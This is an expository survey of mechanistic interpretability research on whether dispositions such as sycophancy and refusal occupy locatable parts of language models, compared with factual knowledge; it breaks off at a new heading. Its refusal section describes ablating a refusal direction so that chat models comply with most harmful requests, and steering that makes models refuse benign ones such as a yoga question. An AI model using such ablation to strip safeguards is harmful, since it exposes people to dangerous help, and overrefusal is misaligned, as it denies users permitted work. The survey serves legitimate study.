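# Whether behavioral dispositions can be located in neural networks as factual knowledge can

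## What it means to locate something in a neural network

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece. Training leaves it with factual knowledge, meaning stored associations that let it answer questions about particular things, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Training also leaves it with dispositions, which are tendencies to act in a certain way under certain conditions, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. Philosophers have long distinguished knowing something from being disposed to do something, but the distinction may not exist inside a network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, look for both, but it is far from settled whether a disposition has a location in the sense that a fact might.

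Suppose an engineer wants to edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) uses this edit as an example and has raters check whether a passage about the Champ de Mars, the park beside the tower, is consistent with the new fact. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) finds that, after the same edit, features connected with Roman history, mythology and the Church appear inside a model, while those connected with French history disappear.

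Suppose the engineer wants the model to flatter its users less. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes a common method for controlling sycophancy, the wider tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. The engineer averages the model's internal activity over sycophantic answers, subtracts the average over honest ones, and adds or subtracts the resulting direction while the model runs. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that flattery has its own direction, separate from agreement. The method can work without revealing where the behavior comes from. Flattery can turn up in a conversation about anything, so there is no single subject, like the Eiffel Tower, whose entry the engineer could rewrite.

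The difference matters because an engineer can remove a behavior by deleting part of the network only if the behavior depends on that part. If flattery has its own mechanism, deleting that mechanism should leave the rest of the model intact. But if the model produces flattery using general skills, such as judging what people like to hear, deleting enough to end the flattery will damage those skills too. For unwanted abilities, *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between lacking the mechanism for a task and merely performing the task badly. The paper's method lets chosen data update only chosen parts of the network during training, partly because the right part is hard to find afterwards.

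Instead of deleting a behavior, an engineer may only want to read it (detect it from the model's internals) or control it (turn it up or down). Deletion is the most demanding of these aims, and evidence useful for one is often of little use for another.

### The parts of a transformer

The language models in question are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. That vector is the starting point of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update for one token at layer l as

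h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h is the residual stream, a is the output of the layer's attention heads and f is the output of its feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron). After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

The stream itself does no processing. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have written, and what one layer writes stays there unless another layer deletes it. The stream may hold hundreds of numbers per token in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

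Attention heads move information between tokens. In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", a head can read from the stream at "Tower" and write to the stream at "in". Each layer runs several heads in parallel, and each head works in a comparatively small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. MLP layers act on each token separately. They multiply the incoming vector by a matrix, pass the results through a nonlinear function, and multiply by a second matrix. The individual values between the two multiplications are the neurons. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), MLP layers do most of the feature extraction from the text.

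Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the entire residual stream, together with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no particular reason to expect any single coordinate of the stream to mean anything. Researchers instead look for directions, which are unit vectors in the space of activations along which some property of the input or the behavior varies. A direction generally involves many coordinates.

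"Where" can also refer to either a model's weights, the fixed numbers that training sets, or its activations, the numbers it computes for one input. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Weight Patching* that a component whose activations look decisive may only be collecting or amplifying signals from earlier in the network. They copied the weights of single heads and neurons into a base model from a version further trained to follow instructions, kept the input fixed, and measured how much of an internal instruction-following state this recovered. The candidate sources were in the shallow layers. Heads in the middle layers gathered and routed the signal, and later components turned it into a response. Instruction following could be said to happen at all three sites, but only the shallow ones are candidates for where its signal originates.

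### The tools

The oldest of the tools is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, date its heyday to 2016–2019, when researchers used probes to catalogue what information was present in activations, much of it grammatical. A probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the activation, w is a learned vector, b is a constant and σ squashes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If p predicts whether the model is about to flatter, the activation contains information about flattery. Whether the model uses that information is a further question, and, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes, a probe cannot by itself answer it.

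Activation patching intervenes on a model's activations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with two landmarks. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component's output with the saved values. If the answer moves from Rome toward Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. The choice of prompts determines what the patch isolates. Both prompts are English statements about a building's location, so the patch leaves those shared features unchanged and isolates the difference in landmark.

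Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations without a second run, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength and the sign. The direction is usually the difference in means, which is the mean activation with the behavior minus the mean activation without it, scaled to length 1. Suppose the activations in a toy stream of three numbers average (1, 2, 3) when the model flatters and (1, 0.5, 1) when it does not. The difference is (0, 1.5, 2), its length is 2.5, and the unit direction is r = (0, 0.6, 0.8).

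Directional ablation deletes whatever part of an activation lies along such a direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, give the operation, which amounts to

h′ = h − (r·h)r

If h = (3, 1, 2) and r is the direction just computed, then r·h = 0 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, which is how much of the direction the activation contains. Multiplying r by 2.2 gives (0, 1.32, 1.76), and subtracting that from h leaves h′ = (3, −0.32, 0.24). A probe along r now reads zero. The ablation changed two of the three coordinates, although it removed only one direction. Steering the same activation with α = 2 would have given (3, 2.2, 3.6), raising the reading along r from 2.2 to 4.2. Arditi and colleagues ablate at every layer and every token position so that no later layer can write the direction back.

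Unlike all of these methods, a sparse autoencoder does not need someone to name the behavior beforehand. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. People then inspect what each feature responds to. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, object that many different dictionaries can score about equally well on this objective, so an easily interpreted feature labeled "flattery" may not be a unit of the model's own computation.

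### Five tests

With these tools one can break the claim that a behavior is localized in some part of a network into five claims:

1. Readable: the part's activations predict the behavior on inputs that played no role in finding the part.
2. Sufficient: adding the part, or switching it on, produces the behavior.
3. Necessary: deleting the part stops the behavior.
4. Specific: neither adding nor deleting the part changes anything else.
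5. Removable: after the deletion the behavior stays away, even under a new prompt, a small push to the activations or brief retraining.

Something can meet some of these criteria and fail others. Suppose a road sign at a junction points left to the coast. Anyone who reads it can predict which way the holiday traffic will go, and anyone who turns it around can send that traffic to the right. The sign is therefore readable and sufficient, even though the coast is not in it. It is not necessary, because drivers with maps still arrive if the council takes it down. It is not specific, because turning it also misdirects people heading for a farm along the same road. Nothing has been removed either, since one handwritten notice brings all the traffic back.

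Much of the literature on steering concerns parts of a network that might influence a behavior without producing it. Joshi and colleagues call what steering finds a "control handle", and place the evidence on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals. Decoding refusal from a layer with a probe does not show that the layer computes refusal. They annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as asserting more than the evidence supported. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary, in which verbs like "encodes" are used in more than one sense, and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

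It is hard to show even that a disposition can be read from a network's activations. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction that would predict whether a model was about to abandon a correct answer under pushback. In a pilot with 52 exchanges, a difference-in-means direction seemed to separate the cases, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On questions held out from the fitting, the score fell to 0.53. With so few examples and 1,536 dimensions in that model's residual stream, almost any labeling will appear to have a direction. With more data, the best held-out score was still only 0.58, while the same procedure detected whether the user had pushed back at all with a perfect score of 1.0. The result covers two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, read just before the reply begins, and is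 little evidence about larger models.

A probe can also detect a behavior accurately in a part of the network where steering has little effect on it. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied the same kind of caving in Gemma-3-4B, a somewhat larger model. A probe on its residual stream detected the behavior with 99.6% accuracy, but steering along the probe's direction raised the model's accuracy after a challenge only from 42.6% to 46.9%. A random push to the MLP layers raised it to 45.1%, and steering a small set of attention heads raised it to 53.6%.

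An intervention can be sufficient to produce a behavior and still work by a route the model does not ordinarily use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows this for patching: overwriting the activations along a chosen direction can change the output even when the model does not normally use that direction for the task. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) separates control of a behavior from the stronger claim that the steering vector has recreated an activation the model computes by itself. Quite different interventions can also change the same behavior, and the behavior is unlikely to be located in all the places they act on. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors that researchers had extracted from a model playing various roles, with no reference to sycophancy, also reduced sycophancy.

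*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) treats a part of the model as necessary if ablating it removes the behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda show why this test and the test for sufficiency can disagree. In patching, researchers can copy activations from a run that shows the behavior into one that does not, to see what restores it, or copy in the opposite direction to see what breaks it. If either of two components is enough, restoring one brings the behavior back but breaking one has no effect, so a failed ablation does not prove that a part is unused. Real models contain something like this in the form of backup heads, which take over when the head that normally performs a task is disabled; in one study they made up about 70% of the lost contribution. If the model needs both components, breaking either one removes the behavior but restoring either one alone does not bring it back, so a successful ablation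 does not prove that a part is sufficient.

A component can also be necessary for a behavior without being specific to it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated the chip of an old games console and disabled its transistors one at a time. Some of these lesions stopped exactly one of three games from starting. It would be wrong to call any of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors implement simple functions such as addition, which only one game happened to need at that point. In language models, a steering direction in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reduced agreement with users who were wrong, but it also reduced agreement with true statements. The model's activations did distinguish the two kinds of agreement, but the steering direction overlapped equally with both.

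Removability is the hardest test, and the only one that depends on what happens after the intervention. A behavior is usually called suppressed if it returns after a new prompt or a little retraining, and removed only if it does not return. Cloud and colleagues cite work in which models pruned of a concept relearned it very quickly, and they suggest this may be because the exact subnetwork for a task is so hard to find after training.

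Not every purpose requires all five. A monitor that raises an alarm needs only readability, and may not need the model's internals at all. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a case in which a cue swayed a model's answers, and a monitor could detect the influence from the final answer alone. Seven patching tests did not find a stable, compact site for that influence. The site may not exist, or the tests may have been too weak to find it. In either case the monitor still works, but an engineer who wanted to remove the behavior would not know which part of the network to change.

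### Compact in what sense

A part that passes the tests may still be large, and "compact" has three meanings that people easily run together.

Something is localized in space if few components carry it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) proposes that facts are located in the MLP modules of the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Genadi and colleagues make the same kind of spatial claim about a disposition, which they locate in a small set of attention heads.

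A behavior is localized in dimension if few directions carry it. This neither implies localization in space nor follows from it. Dozens of heads and MLP layers across the network can write to the same direction in the residual stream, so a one-dimensional behavior can be spatially spread out. A single head has 64 or 128 dimensions, so a behavior confined to one head can still occupy many directions. Joshi and colleagues add that finding one good direction does not show that there is only one. A property may occupy a subspace of several dimensions, and probes trained on different data will then each recover a different part of it.

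An edit is localized in reach if it changes the model's behavior on few inputs. Meng and colleagues measured this for facts by testing whether an edit changed the model's response to the edited statement, carried over to a paraphrase, and left an unrelated fact intact. For example, an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris should change only the model's answers about the Space Needle. The subject's name roughly marks the boundary between inputs that should be affected and those that should not. For flattery, the boundary is a condition, something like "the user would enjoy praise that the work does not deserve". This condition can hold in a conversation about poetry or tax law, and no list of names or phrases picks it out. Adding a fixed vector at every token changes the model's computation whether or not the condition holds.

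## How localized factual knowledge turns out to be

Facts are the natural comparison for dispositions because researchers have claimed to find facts in particular layers and even particular neurons, and have rewritten them one at a time. The rewriting works well, but the claim about location has held up much less well. A disposition that lacks a single location in the network may therefore be no less localized than the average fact.

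### Causal tracing

The best-known evidence comes from Meng and colleagues, who worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run the model predicts "Seattle", and the experimenter saves every activation. In the corrupted run the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer. In the third run the noise stays, but the experimenter puts back one saved state, at one token and one layer, and lets the computation continue from there. Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of the states that can restore the answer. Two differences in probability summarize the result:

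total effect = P(Seattle, clean) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

indirect effect of a state = P(Seattle, corrupted with that state restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

Across 1,000 facts, the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also mattered, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there. The effect at the subject's name was new, and it came mostly from the MLP layers, whose contribution peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

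Meng and colleagues concluded that the network's middle MLP layers take in a vector identifying the subject and output its properties, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

### Writing one new fact

To test this, they treated the second matrix of a single MLP layer, W, as a store of keys and values. The key k is the list of neuron values at the last token of the subject's name, and the value v = Wk is what the layer then writes to the residual stream. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), adds one new pair (k\*, v\*) and disturbs the existing pairs as little as possible, in the sense of least squares:

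Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which directions other keys tend to occupy. The change to W is rank one, meaning it is one column multiplied by one row.

A small example shows how an edit to one key affects others. Let C be the identity matrix and let k\* = (1, 0). Suppose the layer currently maps this key to (2, 1) and the edit should map it to (0, 5). Then Λ = (−2, 4), and the edit shifts the output for any other key by Λ times that key's dot product with k\*. The dot product is 0 for the key (0, 1), so its output does not change. It is 0.6 for the key (0.6, 0.8), so that output shifts by (−1.2, 2.4). An edit to a fact about the Space Needle therefore also changes the outputs for other subjects, to the extent that their keys resemble its own. In a real model, C⁻¹ limits this effect by giving less weight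 to directions that many keys share.

The key is an average over short random texts that end in the subject's name. The value is an output vector optimized to make the model answer "Paris" while leaving its continuation of "Space Needle is a" nearly unchanged. Apart from the choice of layer, this procedure uses no information about where the model had stored "Seattle".

In 7,500 trials that each edited a false fact into the model, the new answer became more probable than the old one practically every time, and in 96.4% of paraphrases. The researchers also asked about similar subjects for which the old answer was correct. The model preferred the correct answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit and 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine, but it still described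 another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer. These results are strong evidence that the edits can control single facts, but they may not show where the model stored them.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, had already looked for facts at a finer scale, in single MLP neurons of BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks in a text. They scored each neuron by integrating its influence on the right answer as its value rises from zero to its usual level w̄:

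score = w̄ × ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

where P is the probability of the right answer. They then kept the neurons that scored highly on most paraphrases of a fact, on the assumption that neurons for grammar or for particular words would drop out. About four neurons per fact remained. That number says little about BERT, however, because the researchers adjusted the threshold until the average fell between two and five.

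Setting the neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, so most of that probability remained. Doubling their activations raised the probability by 31%. Rewriting the neurons' output weights to produce a different answer succeeded in 34.4% of cases. When Meng and colleagues tried the same kind of edit on GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one in only 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% without an edit.

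The search also finds neurons for grammar. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used it to trace the choice between singular words such as "this" and plural ones such as "these" to just two neurons. They argue that MLP weights hold "token expression patterns", regularities in which words follow which, and that these patterns do not amount to knowledge. That conclusion is open to dispute, since the same weights might well store both grammar and facts. But a method that returns a handful of neurons for either one cannot show that facts are stored in a special way.

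Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, goes further and claims that knowledge neurons route information without storing it. He repeated the attribution used to find such neurons on 20 factual prompts in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, then set the top 20 neurons for each prompt to zero. If those neurons held the fact, the right answer should have become less likely. Its probability instead rose by 8 percentage points on average, with increases on 17 of the 20 prompts. Several of the neurons recurred on nearly every prompt and pushed the model toward common words such as "the". Removing them made the answer that attention had already supplied more likely.

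The claim is based on one layer of a model with 124 million parameters. Balogh accepts that MLP layers in the middle of a network may promote correct answers, and he suggests that the last layer works differently because it receives a nearly finished prediction. He leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store anything. His result shows that a neuron can score highly on attribution while working against the fact it supposedly holds, but it does not refute storage in the middle layers.

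### Where tracing points and where edits work

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing a fact to a layer barely helps predict whether editing that layer will succeed, although editing should work best there if the layer holds the fact. The paper tested 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that editing methods usually change, for instance in layers 16 to 20, but editing the usual layers still worked. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

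ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there may have been little left for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. In the most favorable combination, which used the same noisy input as tracing, the tracing results explained about 3% more of the variance. Hase and colleagues hypothesize that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit at one layer could then override what the model has accumulated at others.

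Even for a single fact, tracing can point to different layers depending on the wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that the link from the Eiffel Tower to Paris traced to layers 16, 12 and 20 under three different wordings. These are individual examples, but ROME has to pick one layer to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and finds that the mismatch between tracing results and edit success varies by model. The correlation between the two across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, although three localization methods agreed on where recall took place in Dream.

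Tracing can correctly identify where information passes and still be a poor guide to where an engineer should intervene. Likewise, changing a model's answer by editing layer 6 does not show that the answer came from layer 6.

### More than one path to the same answer

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) gives the most detailed account of why no single layer stands out. The study tested which layers must process an entity's name before the model can answer a question about it, using 2,000 prompts each for LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

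For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the researchers first freeze the state of the name after some layer and feed it to all the layers above. The earliest layer at which they can do this and still get the answer "German" marks the point where the name needs no further processing. They then look for layers below this point that the model can do without. They replace the activations at the skipped layers with activations from a run about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the answer is still "German", the skipped layers were not needed. The search starts from the token vectors and always takes the longest jump that preserves the answer. The remaining layers form a minimal path, meaning that if any of them is dropped, the model no longer answers "German". To look for an alternative path, the researchers repeat the search and let the path end at any depth.

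| Hochman and colleagues | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the main path, counting the token vectors as a step | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Average layer where the main path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer where the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

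The state at the end of the main path was necessary, since overwriting it from that point upward with another entity's state broke the answer in more than 99% of cases. But it was often not sufficient. Supplying it without the earlier steps failed in 44.5% of cases for LLaMA and 56% for Qwen. For about a third of the prompts, the researchers could join the beginning of the main path to the end of the alternative and still get the right answer. They suggest this explains the mismatch between tracing and editing, because an edit can succeed at any step the computation has to pass through, whether or not the fact is stored there.

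The experiment shows that recall is spread across layers and that another path is often available. The search may have missed some paths, so the redundancy figures are a lower bound. Hochman and colleagues also do not know whether the models use the alternative paths without intervention. Because the unit of analysis is a whole layer, the experiment does not measure how much of each layer a path uses, and a six-step path might involve only a few neurons at each step.

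Mixture-of-experts models show similar redundancy. In these models, each MLP layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) asked the same questions in up to 42 languages and looked for experts that were more active in languages where the model answered correctly. They switched off those experts, about 20 of roughly 6,000 for each question. GLM-4.5-Air lost 48.0% of its correct answers and Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 35.5%, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen experts made each model lose about 5%.

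Those are large effects for so small a part of the network, yet more than half of the correct answers remained correct. In GLM-4.5-Air, only 18% of the questions became unanswerable in every language. The method also needs facts that the model can recall in some languages but not in others, and it worked much less well on facts the model could recall in more than 80% of languages. The facts that are easiest to localize may therefore be the ones a model recalls unreliably. Making the router more likely to select the same experts did not help the model answer, which suggests that those experts were necessary for some answers but not sufficient.

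### Neurons for entities

One finding, however, looks like very strict localization. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) searched seven models for "entity cells", single MLP neurons that respond to one person, place or organization. The title refers to the grandmother cell of neuroscience, a hypothetical neuron that fires only for one's grandmother. The researchers gave the model varied prompts about each of 200 popular entities, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump". After standardizing activations against unrelated prompts, they ranked neurons by the square of their average activation divided by its spread, so that the top neuron was both strongly and consistently active.

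In Qwen2.5-7B, where the evidence is clearest, 99% of the top-ranked neurons were in the first six layers. The neuron for Barack Obama ranked first for most misspellings and variants of his name, and the neuron for Paris did so across languages. When the researchers multiplied the Obama neuron's activation by −3, the model's recall of facts about Obama fell to 12% of its normal level, while recall about Trump hardly changed. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test. To test whether one neuron was enough for recall, the researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average state of all entities, and switched on the original entity's neuron. On questions the model could normally answer, the right answer was among its top five guesses 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on another entity's neuron.

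In some respects, the tests favor finding localized knowledge. Multiplying a neuron's activation by a negative number pushes the model away from an entity, which is a stronger intervention than deleting the neuron, so the result overstates how necessary the neuron is. The researchers also chose the injection strength separately for each entity. In their list, Madrid and Atlético de Madrid share one top-ranked neuron, and Troy and Helen of Troy share another. The causal effects were much less consistent outside the Qwen family.

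Entity cells, even taken at face value, do not contradict the evidence for distributed recall. The Obama neuron gives access to his wife's name, his party and his birthplace, so it can hardly contain any one of these facts. Yona and colleagues describe such neurons as gating access to "distributed factual circuits". There is some reason for caution about this account, since Hochman and colleagues could decode an entity's full name at some step of the main path in only 12.9% of cases for LLaMA and 9.1% for Qwen. However, a model may be able to use an entity's identity in a form that does not easily decode into a name.

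### What is compact about a fact

The compact part of a fact is mostly its key, the representation of its subject. A model has to identify the subject before it can recall anything about it, and the subject's name appears at a definite position in the prompt. ROME uses that position to choose k\*, and the search for entity cells uses it too. A rank-one change to one matrix is enough to edit a fact, but such small edits are not unique to facts, since researchers have also installed behaviors with rank-one updates.

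An edit affects few of a model's other answers, and which ones it affects depends more on wording than on meaning. Niu and colleagues point out that an edit making Rome the capital of Canada should also hold when the statement is reversed to "Canada's capital is Rome", and that an edit about what a dentist does for a toothache should also apply to tooth pain. ROME edits did poorly on both kinds of test. They also cite earlier work in which edits carried over to about 90% of paraphrases but only 50% of simple consequences. For example, a model edited to say that someone went to university at Harvard may fail to infer that he studied in Boston.

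Language models do not store facts the way a database does. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested whether a model uses the same parameters for a fact when the format of the question changes, for example from an open question to multiple choice. For each fact and format, they trained a mask to select a small set of attention heads and neurons that was necessary, sufficient and specific. In OLMo-2-7B, deleting the set for one format reduced accuracy on a country's official language by 29% to 89% in that format, and by at most 8% in other formats or for other countries. Mask training rewarded this separation, so the result does not prove that each set contains a complete copy of the fact. But a related model, OLMo-3-7B, also showed a separation between formats during training. In 47.9% of testable cases, the model could recall a fact in one format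 and handle a second format in general, but could not yet recall the fact in the second.

This matters most when trying to remove a fact. When Elhelo and colleagues deleted the components for one format in Gemma-2-9B, the model's accuracy at naming the countries of landmarks fell by between 20% and 72% when it answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned in writing first. The model could still use much of the knowledge that the deletion had seemed to remove, so under the fifth test the deletion partly suppressed the facts rather than removing them.

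Most facts seem to lack a single storage site, so it would be unfair to require one for a disposition. It is fairer to compare dispositions with facts on whether they have a key and how far an edit reaches. Facts have an advantage on both, though this may be partly due to how researchers chose them. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that most editing research uses associations between a subject, a relation and an object because these are the easiest to work with, and that other kinds of learning may or may not follow the same pattern. Flattery has no subject in this sense, so its key, if it has one, would have to be something in the activations that indicates that the condition for flattery holds.

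## Behaviors that run through a single direction

The best evidence that a disposition has such a signal comes from refusal. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and in 2024 Arditi and colleagues found one direction in the residual stream that largely controlled whether a model refused. Later studies found more directions involved in refusal and distinguished refusing a request from recognizing that it is harmful.

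### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from the mean activation on 128 harmful ones. They did this at every layer and at each token between the instruction and the reply, which gave them many candidate directions.

They then kept the candidate whose deletion most reduced refusal on a separate set of prompts. Adding it also had to cause refusals of harmless requests, and deleting it had to barely change the responses to harmless requests. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only encode the opening words of a refusal. The chosen directions came from layers between 26% and 78% of the way through the networks.

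The researchers chose each direction for its effects on one set of prompts, so its success on those prompts is weak evidence. But the directions also worked on new prompts. Deleting the directions sharply reduced refusal of 100 harmful instructions, and adding them made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, one model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

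The deletion hardly changed most capability scores, and the average drop was less than 1%. One exception was Qwen 7B, whose score on a school mathematics test fell from 48.1 to 41.8. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this test's questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

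The direction was evidently not strictly necessary for refusal either. After the deletion, Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but only 22.6% when it had its default one. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B.

In online comments, Arditi reported that copying the outputs of just six attention heads at one token could make Llama-2 7B refuse. But disabling the heads his team had found did not stop the model from refusing harmful requests, which he took as a sign of "other pathways". Refusal looked localized to a single direction but not to individual components.

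### Cones and categories

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the claim about dimension as well. Instead of averaging activations, they trained directions to have the desired effects on refusal. They then looked for whole cones of such directions. A cone contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

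where the vectors b are at right angles to each other. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as dimensions were added. Larger models supported larger cones, possibly because their residual streams have more room.

Simple geometry could partly explain this. Suppose a behavior depends on only one direction, c, and an experimenter uses another direction, d, at an angle θ to it. Steering by αd raises the component along c by α cos θ, so any direction that points even roughly the same way as c can control the behavior if the push is strong enough. Deleting d from an activation that lies along c leaves 1 − cos²θ of that component. If the cosine is 0.5, steering is half as effective as it would be along c, but deletion leaves 75% of the component.

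Wollschläger and colleagues addressed this by looking for directions that do not affect one another. Two directions r and v can affect one another even when they are at right angles (r·v = 0). Deleting v leaves the activation's component along r unchanged at that point in the network, but later layers then compute from an altered activation and may write less along r. The researchers observed this effect whichever of the two directions they deleted. They therefore required that deleting either direction leave the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer.

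They found several directions that came close to meeting this condition and still affected refusal, though each new one tended to have a weaker effect. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting more of these directions together reduced refusal further, and deleting four or more reduced it more than deleting the original difference-in-means direction did. This suggests that refusal involves several mechanisms, though training can also find mechanisms that a model does not ordinarily use, and the researchers trained every direction on the same target responses, generated with the original refusal direction. They did show that altered prompts could weaken the signal along one of the new directions, so inputs can at least affect it.

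The models may also have several kinds of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) extracted directions for 11 kinds in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The kinds included refusing to help with crimes, declining to give professional advice, turning down incomplete requests, and responding to questions that assume the model is human. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest.

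Steering along any of the 11 nevertheless had much the same effect. Refusals of benign requests rose along with refusals of inappropriate ones. When the researchers steered Gemma along the direction for questions that assume it is human, it refused every inappropriate request and 97% of benign ones. At that strength, almost any effective direction would give similar results, because refusal rates cannot exceed 100%, but the two rates also rose together at lower strengths. The directions differed mainly in the wording they produced. One led the model to emphasize that it was not human, and another led it to express confusion briefly.

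Joad and colleagues explain this with features from sparse autoencoders. For each kind of refusal, they selected the ten features that most clearly distinguished refused requests from benign requests the model had answered. A common core of features recurred across many kinds of refusal, while others, such as one for legal disclaimers, appeared in only one or a few. Steering along the average of the ten features for a given kind of refusal reproduced the same trade-off.

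Deleting the directions revealed more of the differences between them. On a shared pool of requests, deleting a single category's direction stopped fewer than a quarter of refusals in 27 of the 33 combinations of direction and model. Deleting a direction extracted from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 87.1% in Qwen, 81.1% in Gemma and 69.5% in Llama. This is roughly what one would expect from the geometry above if each category's direction points only partly along a common core, but it does not settle how many mechanisms feed that core. Joad and colleagues also point to earlier work on dormant refusal features that, much like backup heads, become active only when others are suppressed.

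### Recognizing harm and refusing

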